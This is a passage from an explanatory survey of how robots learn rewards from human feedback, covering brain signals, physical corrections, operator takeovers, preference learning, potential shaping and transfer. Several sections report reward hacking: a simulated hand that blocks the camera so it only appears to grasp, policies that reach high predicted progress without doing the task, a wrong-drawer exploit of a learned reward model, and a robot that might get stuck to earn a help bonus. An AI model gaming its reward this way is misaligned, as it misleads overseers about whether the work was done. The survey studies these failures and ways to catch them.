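so an 80% chance of an error gives a reward of 0.2. The researchers combined this with a reward for success and a penalty for collisions. Since r is never negative, it could encourage a robot to prolong a task, as surplus praise does, but every episode here had 1,000 steps.

The EEG recordings came from an earlier study in which 12 people watched a real robot do unexpected things. Kim and colleagues tested the decoder on each person after training it on the other 11. Its accuracy was usually 70–90%, but for some people it was barely better than chance.

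Even an accurate decoder can produce mostly false alarms if mistakes are rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 moments contain a mistake, and the decoder classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It flags 4 of the 5 mistakes but also 19 of the 95 other moments, so about five in six of its alarms are false. A robot that stopped at every alarm would often stop needlessly. Reinforcement learning is less affected by false alarms because it averages over many attempts, and mistakes still receive lower rewards on average than good movements.

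The table shows how often the arm succeeded during each third of its training.

| Reward | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and collisions only | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| With brain signals | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| With a hand-designed dense reward | 6% | 25% | 54% |

The gap of 15 percentage points between the last two rows is substantial, even though results varied widely between runs and Kim and colleagues call the two rows comparable. They didn't test shuffled recordings, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the brain signals.

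The software replayed the old recordings as if they were arriving in real time, so none of the 12 people saw the simulated arm. The researchers don't explain how they matched the recordings to the arm's movements. The experiment suggests that a robot can learn from a reward as noisy as a decoder's output, but it doesn't show that people's brains would respond usefully to a robot that constantly makes mistakes while it learns. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports the same experiment, so it isn't independent evidence.

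Surprise alone might also trigger an error response, even when the action isn't bad, because the original recordings involved actions that violated people's expectations. If so, a robot that found a better but unusual route around an obstacle could lose reward for it.

### Pushing the arm

A push is easier to connect to the robot's behaviour than a frown, because it moves a particular part of the robot at a particular moment. Many robots treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and returns to its planned path once the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) instead treat the push as evidence about the reward. If someone pushes a mug closer to the table, the robot should carry it lower for the rest of the task.

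While the person is pushing, the robot repeats three steps:

1. It bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, and assumes that the person wants this new path.
2. It adjusts its reward weights according to how the features of the two paths differ.
3. It plans the best path under the new weights.

The formula for the second step is

new w = w + α · [Φ(wanted path) − Φ(planned path)]

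where Φ is the list of feature totals along a path and α sets the size of the change. The formula comes from the noisy choice model, with an added assumption that people avoid unnecessary effort. After some approximations, the robot looks for weights that put the return of the wanted path as far as possible above that of the planned one, minus a penalty for changing the weights. The penalty is the squared size of the change divided by 2α, and the formula gives the weights with the best balance between the two.

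Suppose the planned path has a height score of 0.8, the push lowers it to 0.5, the weight on height starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The new weight is

0 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.15

so the robot now loses reward for carrying the mug high. A learned weight can also apply to places the person never touched. If someone pushes the mug towards one table, the robot will carry it lower over a second table too.

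Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with ten people and a real seven-jointed arm, which had to keep a cup upright, keep it near the table or avoid a laptop. The learning arm did each task better than an arm that returned to its original path, and people used less time and force to correct it. They also felt it understood them better, although they didn't find it more predictable. However, the tasks were simple for the robot because it already had the relevant feature and only one weight needed to change.

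#### When a push changes two things

It is hard to push a jointed arm in exactly one direction. Suppose the owner who lowers the mug also tilts it by accident, raising its tilt score from 0.1 to 0.3. The weight on height still becomes −0.15, but the weight on tilt becomes

0 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = +0.10

The robot has learned that carrying the mug low is good, but also that tilting it is good. Its next path may spill the coffee, and the owner would then have to push the robot again to undo the mistake.

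*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem by updating only the weight on the feature that changed most. Here height changed by 0.3 and tilt by 0.2, so the weight on tilt stays at 0. But if the push had changed the tilt by 0.4, the robot would have learned only from the accidental change in tilt.

In simulation, a person who tended to pull the robot arm towards themselves had to correct it at an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. Twelve people then tried both methods on a real arm. When the robot was wrong about both height and tilt, updating one weight at a time gave a more accurate reward. When it was wrong only about height, this method protected the weight on tilt but learned the weight on height less accurately. People felt they had fewer mistakes to undo when the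 robot updated one weight at a time, but how long and how hard they pushed did not differ significantly between the methods.

Both methods also treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that successive pushes are often connected, so a robot should interpret them together.

### Taking over control as a penalty

People usually take over from a robot because something is going wrong. The robot could learn by copying what they do next, but a rushed correction isn't always worth copying. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A car that copied this would learn to brake late, when it should learn to avoid the situation.

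RLIF therefore uses the takeover as the reward signal. The step just before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a state ten steps before that penalty has a return of about −0.90, so the robot also learns to avoid the actions that led to the takeover. RLIF needs no other reward, and the person only has to recognise when the robot is in trouble, even if they can't correct it perfectly.

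A human operator supervised a real robot arm as it learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance. The arm reached 100% success in six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success in seven rounds.

The method depends heavily on when people take over. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts of varying skill, on tasks that included turning a pen with a robot hand. The table shows the final scores, where 100 matches a reference expert.

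| Expert's own score | RLIF, takeovers after poor actions | RLIF, random takeovers | Copying the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| About 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

The robot far outperformed the weaker experts when takeovers were well timed. But the simulation timed them using a separate, more reliable estimate of how good each action was. It therefore assumed that experts who were poor at turning the pen could still judge the turning well, which may be true of many human operators.

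#### Why people take over

Later research suggests that people usually react to a robot's behavior over time rather than to a single bad action. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times, but its chances of success had stopped improving, or had worsened, over the preceding steps. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also found that the decision to step in depends on several aspects of the robot's earlier movement, including whether it looks efficient.

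This partly helps RLIF. If people reacted only to harmful actions, a robot that sits still would never be penalised. Because people also lose patience and take over, it will be. But the last step before a takeover may be no worse than the hundred before it, so it isn't clear which steps should be penalised.

Whether a person intervenes also depends on what they expect the robot to do. *MILE* (2025) models a person who takes over because they predict that the robot will break a jar, but who also considers the effort of stepping in. The robot is penalised for a mistake it wasn't going to make if the prediction is wrong, and a real mistake may go unpenalised if stepping in is too much trouble.

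Even the same person is inconsistent about when to take over from a robot. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

#### Allowing for late and inconsistent takeovers

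The simplest adjustment is to spread the penalty over the steps before a takeover. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the penalty is largest just before the takeover and smaller for earlier steps. Only the first few takeovers in an episode are penalised, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) instead assumes that a person tolerates errors until they add up to some threshold, and uses this to turn takeovers into preferences between pairs of behaviours.

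Zhang and colleagues keep the penalty of −1 but learn the distribution of returns that could follow an action, not just the average. Suppose one action always leads to a return of −0.5, while another leads to −1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Both average −0.5, but the worse half of the second action's returns are all −1, so their robot chooses the first. The method also rewards success, and its success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's.

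Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for the steps under human control instead of a penalty for the step before the human takes over. They found that people's corrections were often worse than their ordinary demonstrations, so the bonus encourages the robot to explore similar actions without treating the corrections as ideal. However, the robot might learn to get stuck on purpose, because it receives the bonus when a human helps.

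To prevent this, the robot keeps two estimates of an action's value. One counts only the task reward. The other adds the bonus b for the current step but takes all future value from the first:

Q_bonus = r + b + γ · Q_task(next step)

With a bonus of 1, γ = 0.99 and no other reward, a single estimate would give the step before a takeover a value of 0.99, whereas using two estimates gives it a value of 0, so the robot has no reason to seek help. The method achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods in simulation and on real robots, but unlike RLIF, it needs a separate reward for success.

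### Effort, calibration and privacy

Of these signals, only facial reactions take almost no extra effort to collect. The EEG recordings required a 32-channel system, pushes require someone within reach of the arm, and takeovers require an operator who watches throughout. However, Cui and colleagues expect reactions to be less informative than deliberate feedback over the same amount of time. Their participants also sat in an isolated room with nothing else to react to. In a kitchen, someone might frown at their phone, and the robot would have to distinguish that frown from a reaction to its own behavior.

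Software can take over some of the supervision. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a learned agent helps decide when a robot needs correcting. On five real tasks, this cut human interventions by 57% compared with an established method, HIL-SERL, while average success rose by 8.6%. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains the agent alongside the robot's policy so that the agent's timing can adapt. But a correction started by software doesn't show what a person thought of the robot's behaviour, so this approach leaves less human evidence for learning a reward.

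Some people's reactions and brain signals are also harder to decode than others'. The Robotaxi network generally did badly on the same faces that the researchers had found difficult. Cui and colleagues expect that training on a particular person would help, but they haven't tested this. Their participants were 18 to 28 years old, so the network may misread people unlike them. With EEG, a decoder that needs no individual calibration is convenient, but it barely works for some people. Some participants' signals trained the arm better than the dense reward did, while others' trained it less well. Kim and colleagues suggest that signal quality, the strength of each person's error response and their attention could all contribute to these differences.

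People give these signals without deciding to, which makes the signals convenient but also creates privacy risks. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could record people's reactions to adverts or political messages without consent, infer their beliefs about sensitive topics and use this to influence them. The researchers did not measure any such harms. They also point out that people who know a robot is learning from their faces could fake reactions to manipulate it, which could be dangerous if the robot is navigating a busy hospital.

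## Training the robot on a learned reward and catching its errors

A reward model only scores behaviour, so researchers must still train a policy on its scores. The policy can learn while the robot practises or from stored recordings. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's choices. Training on a learned reward also brings out its errors, so researchers need ways to catch them.

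### Practising while the reward changes

When people answer queries during training, the reward model keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues therefore used on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's latest attempts and then discard them. This keeps the scores up to date, but the robot needs a great deal of practice. Off-policy algorithms store old attempts and reuse them, which reduces the practice needed, but the stored scores go out of date. An early reward model might give 0.7 to a step in which a walking robot drags itself along, and a later one might give the same step 0.2. If the 0.7 is still stored, the policy learns from contradictory rewards.

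*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) rescores every stored step whenever the reward model changes, which requires no new human answers or robot movement.

PEBBLE also changes what happens before anyone answers a query. A robot with a random policy mostly twitches, and people struggle to say which of two twitches is better. The robot therefore spends its first 10,000 steps exploring without human input. Its reward for each state is

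r = log(distance to the k-th nearest stored state)

so it earns more for reaching positions unlike any it has been in before. People then see more varied clips from the start, and their first answers are more informative. After that, the robot alternates between collecting answers, refitting the reward model, rescoring its store and practising.

On three simulated movement tasks, PEBBLE did as well with 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher as the same algorithm did with the true reward. Even with 2,100 answers, a version of the 2017 method did worse than its own underlying algorithm trained on the true reward. On a four-legged robot, rescoring alone improved results a lot, and exploring first improved them further. Lee and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 queries, while Christiano and colleagues used 900. Both teams answered the queries themselves, so this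 comparison is informal.

### Copying the better parts of old recordings

A robot holding a knife can't safely begin with 10,000 steps of exploration. Offline learning avoids this exploration. Cabi and colleagues used it to train policies on hundreds of hours of rescored recordings. A simple offline method is weighted copying, in which the policy imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with higher rewards.

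Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, used weighted copying to refine a real arm's peeling. The arm first learned to peel from human demonstrations, 50 to 200 in all. One expert then rated the recordings in two ways, choosing one of six thickness categories for every half-second of peel and giving the whole peel a score from 0 to 9. A reward model learned to predict a weighted sum of the two ratings. The researchers froze the original policy and trained a small network to add corrections to its actions, weighting each recorded step by

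weight = exp(β · r) / average of exp(β · r)

If β is 2, for example, a step with a reward of 1 counts about 7.4 times as much as a step with a reward of 0.

The table gives the share of peels that scored above 3, followed by the average score.

| How the researchers refined the policy | Apple | Potato |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 60%, 3.8 | 80%, 5.9 |
| Weighted copying, both ratings | 100%, 7.1 | 100%, 7.3 |
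| Weighted copying, thickness only | 40%, 3.8 | 60%, 4.0 |
| Weighted copying, overall score only | 0%, 1.4 | 60%, 4.4 |
| Weighting by estimated long-term value, both ratings | 0%, 0.2 | 0%, 2.6 |

Each success rate comes from five trials, so the improvement on apples is two more successful peels. The average scores are better evidence, since they nearly doubled on apples. Refining the policy with only one of the two ratings never raised the success rate and usually lowered it, so an incomplete reward can be worse than none. The method in the last row, a form of offline reinforcement learning, also had to estimate how each action would affect later rewards. With so few recordings, those estimates may have been too inaccurate to be useful.

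The expert's scale also defined success, so the experiment shows that the robot learned to peel the way one person wanted. Lin and colleagues leave disagreement between annotators to later work.

### Telling the policy which actions were good

Weighted copying makes little use of poor attempts. Torne and colleagues instead kept every attempt and gave the policy each attempt's scores as an input, so that an operator could later ask for high scores. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) do something similar in *π∗0.6*, with a single label per action. Their policy, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

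A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step costs 1 point, success adds nothing, and failure costs a large fixed amount. From these rewards, a second network learns a value V for each moment, which is roughly minus the number of steps left until success. The advantage of an action is then

A = rewards over the next N steps + V(afterwards) − V(now)

Suppose the network predicts that a robot folding a shirt is 120 steps from finishing, and 50 steps later it predicts 60 more. The advantage is −50 − 60 + 120 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of schedule. If the shirt had slipped and the network predicted 90 more steps instead, the advantage would be −20.

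During training, the policy receives the text "Advantage: positive" as an extra input for actions with an advantage above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. It learns to imitate both kinds of action, and in use it always receives the positive label. Human corrections are also labeled positive on the assumption that they are good, though Teegavarapu and colleagues found that they often weren't.

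Practice with this method more than doubled the number of espressos the robots made and assorted laundry items they folded per hour, and roughly halved their failure rate. On a simpler laundry task, Amin and colleagues used the same data to train robots with a form of weighted copying and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Robots trained either way folded far fewer items per hour than those trained with this method. This is consistent with the peeling result, because the laundry robots had hundreds of their own attempts to learn from, including failures, while the peeling robot had a small set of demonstrations.

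The method can also correct a specific error. The robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down, so the researchers counted only collar-up folds as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. People still had to label the outcomes and reset the scene.

### Learning from choices without a reward model

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) removes the reward model altogether. It assumes that people choose by regret, as Knox and colleagues proposed, and a clip's regret depends on the advantages of its actions. In a type of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied behaviour, the best policy's advantage for an action is proportional to the logarithm of the probability with which it takes that action. The method can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula. Without discounting, this gives

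P(A chosen over B) = exp(α · L(A)) / [exp(α · L(A)) + exp(α · L(B))]

where L(A) is the sum of log π(action | state) over clip A, and α is a constant.

With α at 1, exp(L(A)) is the product of the probabilities the policy gives to the actions in clip A. If those are 0.5 and 0.4, the product is 0.2. If the probabilities for clip B are 0.5 and 0.2, its product is 0.1. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. If the person chooses A, training makes A's actions more likely relative to B's. This is ordinary supervised learning, so the robot doesn't have to practise and nobody has to tune a reinforcement learning algorithm.

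Training a policy directly on human feedback leaves no separate reward model to score new behaviour. With a reward model, the robot can keep practising after people stop giving feedback, and researchers can rescore old recordings or watch the scores beside a video to look for mistakes. A policy's probabilities apply only to its own robot's actions, so an arm with different joints couldn't use them directly, but a reward based on camera images might still work. Tian and colleagues combined the two approaches in RAPL, using a learned reward to generate rankings and then training the policy directly on them.

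### When progress rewards favour waiting

Many reward models predict progress from 0 to 1, and it seems natural to pay the robot that amount at every step. Suppose a robot delivers a mug in ten equal steps and the episode then ends. It earns

0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5

A robot that holds the mug just above the table for 50 steps, at a progress of 0.8, earns 0.8 × 50 = 40, so training would favour a robot that never puts the mug down.

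Rewarding changes in progress solves this problem. The robot that finishes earns 1.0 in total, and the one that hovers earns 0.8 however long it waits. Subtracting 1 point per step would also work here, since the robot would lose 10 points by hovering and only 4.5 by finishing. But the problem doesn't arise in every experiment. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tried a more careful formula and found that rewarding progress at every step was sufficient.

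*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) proves that rewarding changes in progress can still go wrong if later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a robot that reaches 0.8 progress in ten equal steps and then gets stuck earns a total reward of about 0.76. A robot that finishes the task in 100 equal steps earns only 0.63, because most of its progress comes later.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of helper term that avoids such problems. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

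F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the task's own reward. Over two steps, the discounted helper terms add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

and the potential of the middle state cancels out. Over a whole trajectory, only the first and last potentials remain. The last one shrinks towards zero in a long episode, and designers set it to zero when an episode ends. Every trajectory from the same starting point therefore gets the same total, −Φ(s₀), and the best policy stays the same. If Φ is progress, a robot hovering at 0.8 gets 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008 per step, which gradually takes back what it earned by getting there.

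Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added term can change the best policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the task works. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. Skalse and colleagues later described every change to a reward that preserves the best policies. Because a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, it can't define the task. It can help the robot learn sooner, but it can't correct an underlying reward that isn't higher for delivering the mug than for hovering.

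### Reward exploitation on robots

Even with a sound formula, the scores can be wrong. In 2017, researchers used human comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp objects. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model had learned to reward what people believed they saw, so more comparisons based on the same camera view might have made the problem worse. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

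A robot can also score well on a handwritten reward without behaving as intended. In the PEBBLE experiments, a simulated two-legged walker got the maximum score from a standard reward while using only one leg. After people answered 200 queries about its behavior, it walked on both legs.

The usual sign of exploitation is that the learned reward keeps rising while independently judged success does not. Schroeder and colleagues compared the two in robots that learned from scratch with a vision-language model as their only source of reward. When GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the reward, the robots often reached high predicted progress without doing the task. With the researchers' own model, failures more often had both low predicted progress and low true success. In those cases the model's scores correctly reflected the robot's failure but were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

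SOLE-R1 learned from good demonstrations and altered versions of them, including simulations in which the robot moved randomly and real videos with sections played backwards. When the training data lacked authentic failed or clumsy attempts, the model gave high scores to scenes that only looked close to the goal, and the robot exploited the reward substantially more.

#### The wrong drawer

A robot can also exploit errors in a learned reward while its true success rate is rising. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the arm failed the task and opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record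 of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had much the same effect as Robometer.

A standard accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, when the failures were wrong-drawer failures. Most other failures involved little progress and got low scores, which made the model look accurate overall.

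Those low scores are also why both outcomes became more common. If training maximises reward while penalising departures from the original policy, the best new policy multiplies each trajectory's original probability by exp(r / β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the trajectory's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The average Robometer score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and, by subtraction, about 0.18 for everything else. The last column below uses an invented β of 0.5 and gives every attempt its group's average score.

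| Outcome | Average score | Share before training | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 0.64 | 17% | 30% |
| Failed, upper drawer opened | 0.61 | 14% | 23% |
| Other failures | 0.18 | 69% | 47% |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common during training because the learned reward scores them far above most of the attempts they replace, even though it scores them slightly below successes. Training more gently only slows the increase.

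The fault carried over to a physical arm. Wrong-drawer failures made up 24.2% of its attempts after training in simulation with Robometer, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training with the simulator's own success signal.

### Finding and correcting the errors

The most direct remedy is to keep asking people about the robot's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues did this throughout training, and Cabi and colleagues added new sketches between rounds. This works if people can see the fault, which they couldn't when the hand was in front of the camera. People also need to record what went wrong, because the overall success rate in the drawer experiment was improving despite the errors.

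Disagreement among several reward models is commonly used to choose queries, and it can also reveal unnoticed errors. If three models score a behaviour 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, at least one is wrong, so researchers can ask a person about it or use the lowest score in the meantime. PEBBLE used three models, and asking about clips on which they disagreed worked better than asking about random clips for the four-legged robot, but made no difference on easier tasks. Comparing models can miss errors they share. Both Robometer and RoboReward-8B scored wrong-drawer failures well above their averages, so using the lower of the two scores would probably not have prevented the problem.

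Another approach is to correct the scores before training a reward model on them. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, had GPT-5-mini score robot videos from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. In about 20% of the pairs, the video that lost the comparison had the higher score. Because the comparisons agreed better with human judgements, the researchers trusted them and changed the scores as little as possible to fit the comparisons.

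Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two scores are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3. The corrected scores, 1, 3, 3 and 5, no longer conflict with the ranking, but they also no longer distinguish between the middle two videos.

By design, this removed every such conflict from the training data. The 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on the corrected data gave scores and comparisons of new videos that agreed 71.9% of the time, up from 64.8% with uncorrected data. Its overall accuracy rose by less than a point. Wang and colleagues proved that if the comparisons are right, the correction can't move the unrounded scores further from the truth. But if GPT-5-mini preferred the video with the wrong drawer, the correction would pass that error on to the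 scores. The researchers also tested the reward model by using it to improve generated videos of robot tasks, but they didn't use it to train a robot.

Luo and colleagues propose a check that can warn of reward exploitation before training starts. Researchers run the untrained policy between 120 and 512 times, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies, although two were made after training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. The check predicted an increase in wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements, and there their share rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two it fell to zero. Researchers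 can only check for wrong outcomes that they have thought to label.

For tasks trained in simulation, the researchers also found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position, and Robometer scores the redrawn images. An arm that wrongly opened the upper drawer gets no credit, because the drawer appears unmoved. With this reward, wrong-cube stacks disappeared and successful stacks rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures fell from 24.2% to 10.8% of attempts, while the success rate stayed about the same.

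## Testing whether a learned reward works on a new task

Transfer means using a learned reward outside the setting where people taught it. A reward that transfers saves the owner from teaching the robot again whenever someone moves the laptop or buys a new one. Most of the experiments described so far tested a reward on the task it came from, using the policy trained alongside it. Those tests are weak evidence that the reward will work on other tasks, and sometimes even on the same task.

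### What changes and what must stay fixed

Four things can change between teaching a reward and using it. The last row of the table includes dynamics, meaning how the world responds to the robot's actions.

| What changes | Example | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Scene or objects | The laptop moves, or a tablet replaces it | What the person wants, and the robot's way of measuring it |
| Person | A guest uses the robot | The features that people care about, though not their weights |
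| Task | The robot clears the table instead of serving coffee | Some parts of the job, such as gripping firmly and avoiding collisions |
| Robot or dynamics | The new arm has different joints, or the table is slippery | What counts as a good result, described without reference to the old robot's movements |

A new person usually has to give some feedback to set the weights, even if the features carry over, as they did for SIRL's held-out users. In the other three cases, researchers hope the reward will work with little or no new feedback.

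### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the owner most wants the mug at their seat, would accept it on the counter, and least wants it on the laptop. The robot has learned that the seat is best, but it ranks the laptop above the counter. It delivers the mug correctly until a cake tin takes up the space at the seat, and then it puts the mug on the laptop. This adapts an example from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020). One comparison between the counter and the laptop would have revealed the error, but a robot that always reaches the seat produces no clips of the mug in either place.

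Skalse and colleagues explained that when several rewards fit the same feedback, the ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same policy. Rewards that lead to the same policy in one kitchen can still lead to different policies in another.

Suppose pushing a mug across the table leaves it in the middle half the time and at the edge half the time. Rewards of +2 for the middle and −2 for the edge average to 0, as do rewards of 0 for both. No number of demonstrations from someone who acts on the average can distinguish these rewards. On a slippery table, where the mug ends up at the edge 90% of the time, the averages become −1.6 and 0. A robot that wrongly learned rewards of 0 for both would keep pushing the mug when it should carry it.

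Feedback also leaves the reward undetermined for anything that can't happen during teaching. If the robot's arm is too short to reach the cat's bowl, people's answers won't cover putting the mug in the bowl, and a robot with a longer arm could behave unpredictably around it. More feedback of the same kind doesn't help, but Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks.

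*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a case with no human error. A network trained on the true reward values in a small grid world matched them closely on an expert's paths. In a changed version of that world, the same network would have rewarded the agent for going to an object that destroyed the goal.

### When the old environment gets into the reward

Knox and colleagues found that a learned reward may be close to the optimal advantage, which in the mug example was 0 for each step towards the seat and −2 for each step away. Suppose a trolley blocks the direct route, and the way round begins with three steps away from the seat. Under the learned scores, the robot loses 6 points for those steps and nothing for pushing against the trolley. Under the true reward, which is −1 per step until delivery, the robot would have gone round.

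Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this happens. The advantage is the true reward plus a potential-shaping term:

A(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state and V is the best return available from a state. Potential shaping is normally harmless, because the middle terms cancel along a trajectory. But a reward that takes only the state and action as input has to assume which s′ will follow. When the trolley changes what follows, the terms no longer cancel. V itself also describes the old kitchen.

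Their method, AIRL, learns from demonstrations and tries to separate the two parts. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the robot's, using

D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a | s)]

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the robot's policy takes action a in state s. If exp(f) is 0.6 and π(a | s) is 0.2, the classifier gives a 75% chance that the step came from the expert. Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the policy to produce steps that look more like the expert's. Afterwards, the researchers keep g as the reward and discard h, which has absorbed the shaping.

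The function g depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour equals the true one plus a constant. The learned reward therefore leads to the right policy under any dynamics.

The researchers tested whether a learned reward works on a new task by teaching a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrinking and disabling its two front legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward, which depends on the robot's state but not its actions, turned the body to face forwards and crawled on the back legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward. A policy that had imitated the original robot scored −58.8 and didn't move forwards. In a second test, the researchers moved the wall in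 a maze, and only the state-only reward consistently led to the goal.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower performance. On an unchanged running task called HalfCheetah, the state-only reward led to a score of 892, compared with 1,840 when the reward could also depend on actions. The true reward in that task includes a penalty for large actions, which a function of the state can't express directly. A state-only reward would have the same problem representing people's preference for avoiding jerky movements.

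### Accurate predictions and bad policies

A common way to test a reward model is to check whether it predicts preferences that it didn't train on. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that this test can be misleading. For each task, they made 324 trajectories by mixing an expert's actions with random ones, and used the true reward to label all 52,326 possible pairs. They fitted a reward model to these labels, tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, and trained policies on it.

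| Simulated task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the learned reward assigned an average of 277 points to the policy trained on it and only 124 to the much better policy trained on the true reward, so the reinforcement learning algorithm did not cause the poor performance.

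Nearly all the feeding trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance (positive in front of the mouth, negative behind it) instead of a smaller absolute distance. With the signed version, a spoon ten centimetres behind the mouth scores better than one at the mouth. Both versions rank almost every test pair the same way, but a policy trained to maximise the learned reward moved the spoon past the person's head. In the reaching task, reward was slightly correlated with joint speed in the training data, and the robot learned to spin.

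Training the policy was enough to take the robot into situations that the comparisons didn't cover, even though the scene and the task stayed the same. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" and compares it to a known failure in a video game, where agents learn to run right instead of collecting the coin because the coin is always on the right.

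Tien and colleagues tried several remedies. Removing inputs that didn't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It didn't help with feeding, because the reward needs the distance to the mouth as an input. Larger networks didn't reliably help. More comparisons raised success at scratching only from 0% to 1%, but adding an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch improved it drastically. Fifty rounds of adding comparisons of the latest policy's behaviour didn't solve the problem, although the researchers call that test preliminary.

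A learned reward can also fail because the reward model can't observe something the task depends on. When the reward model couldn't detect the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy that couldn't detect the food still succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward. A robot may therefore need extra sensors while people are teaching it, even if it can do the job without them.

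Scripts generated all the preferences in these experiments. Random errors in the answers made the policies worse but sometimes didn't lower the test accuracy, so answers from people probably wouldn't make the accuracy test any more reliable.

### Training new policies from scratch

When a reward model and a policy learn together, the policy learns from every version of the reward, so the final version alone may not be enough to train a new policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the final reward and using it to train new policies that started from random behaviour.

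In HalfCheetah, with 2,000 scripted comparisons per run, they varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. Longer training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse, so anyone judging the rewards by the original policies would have picked the wrong setting.

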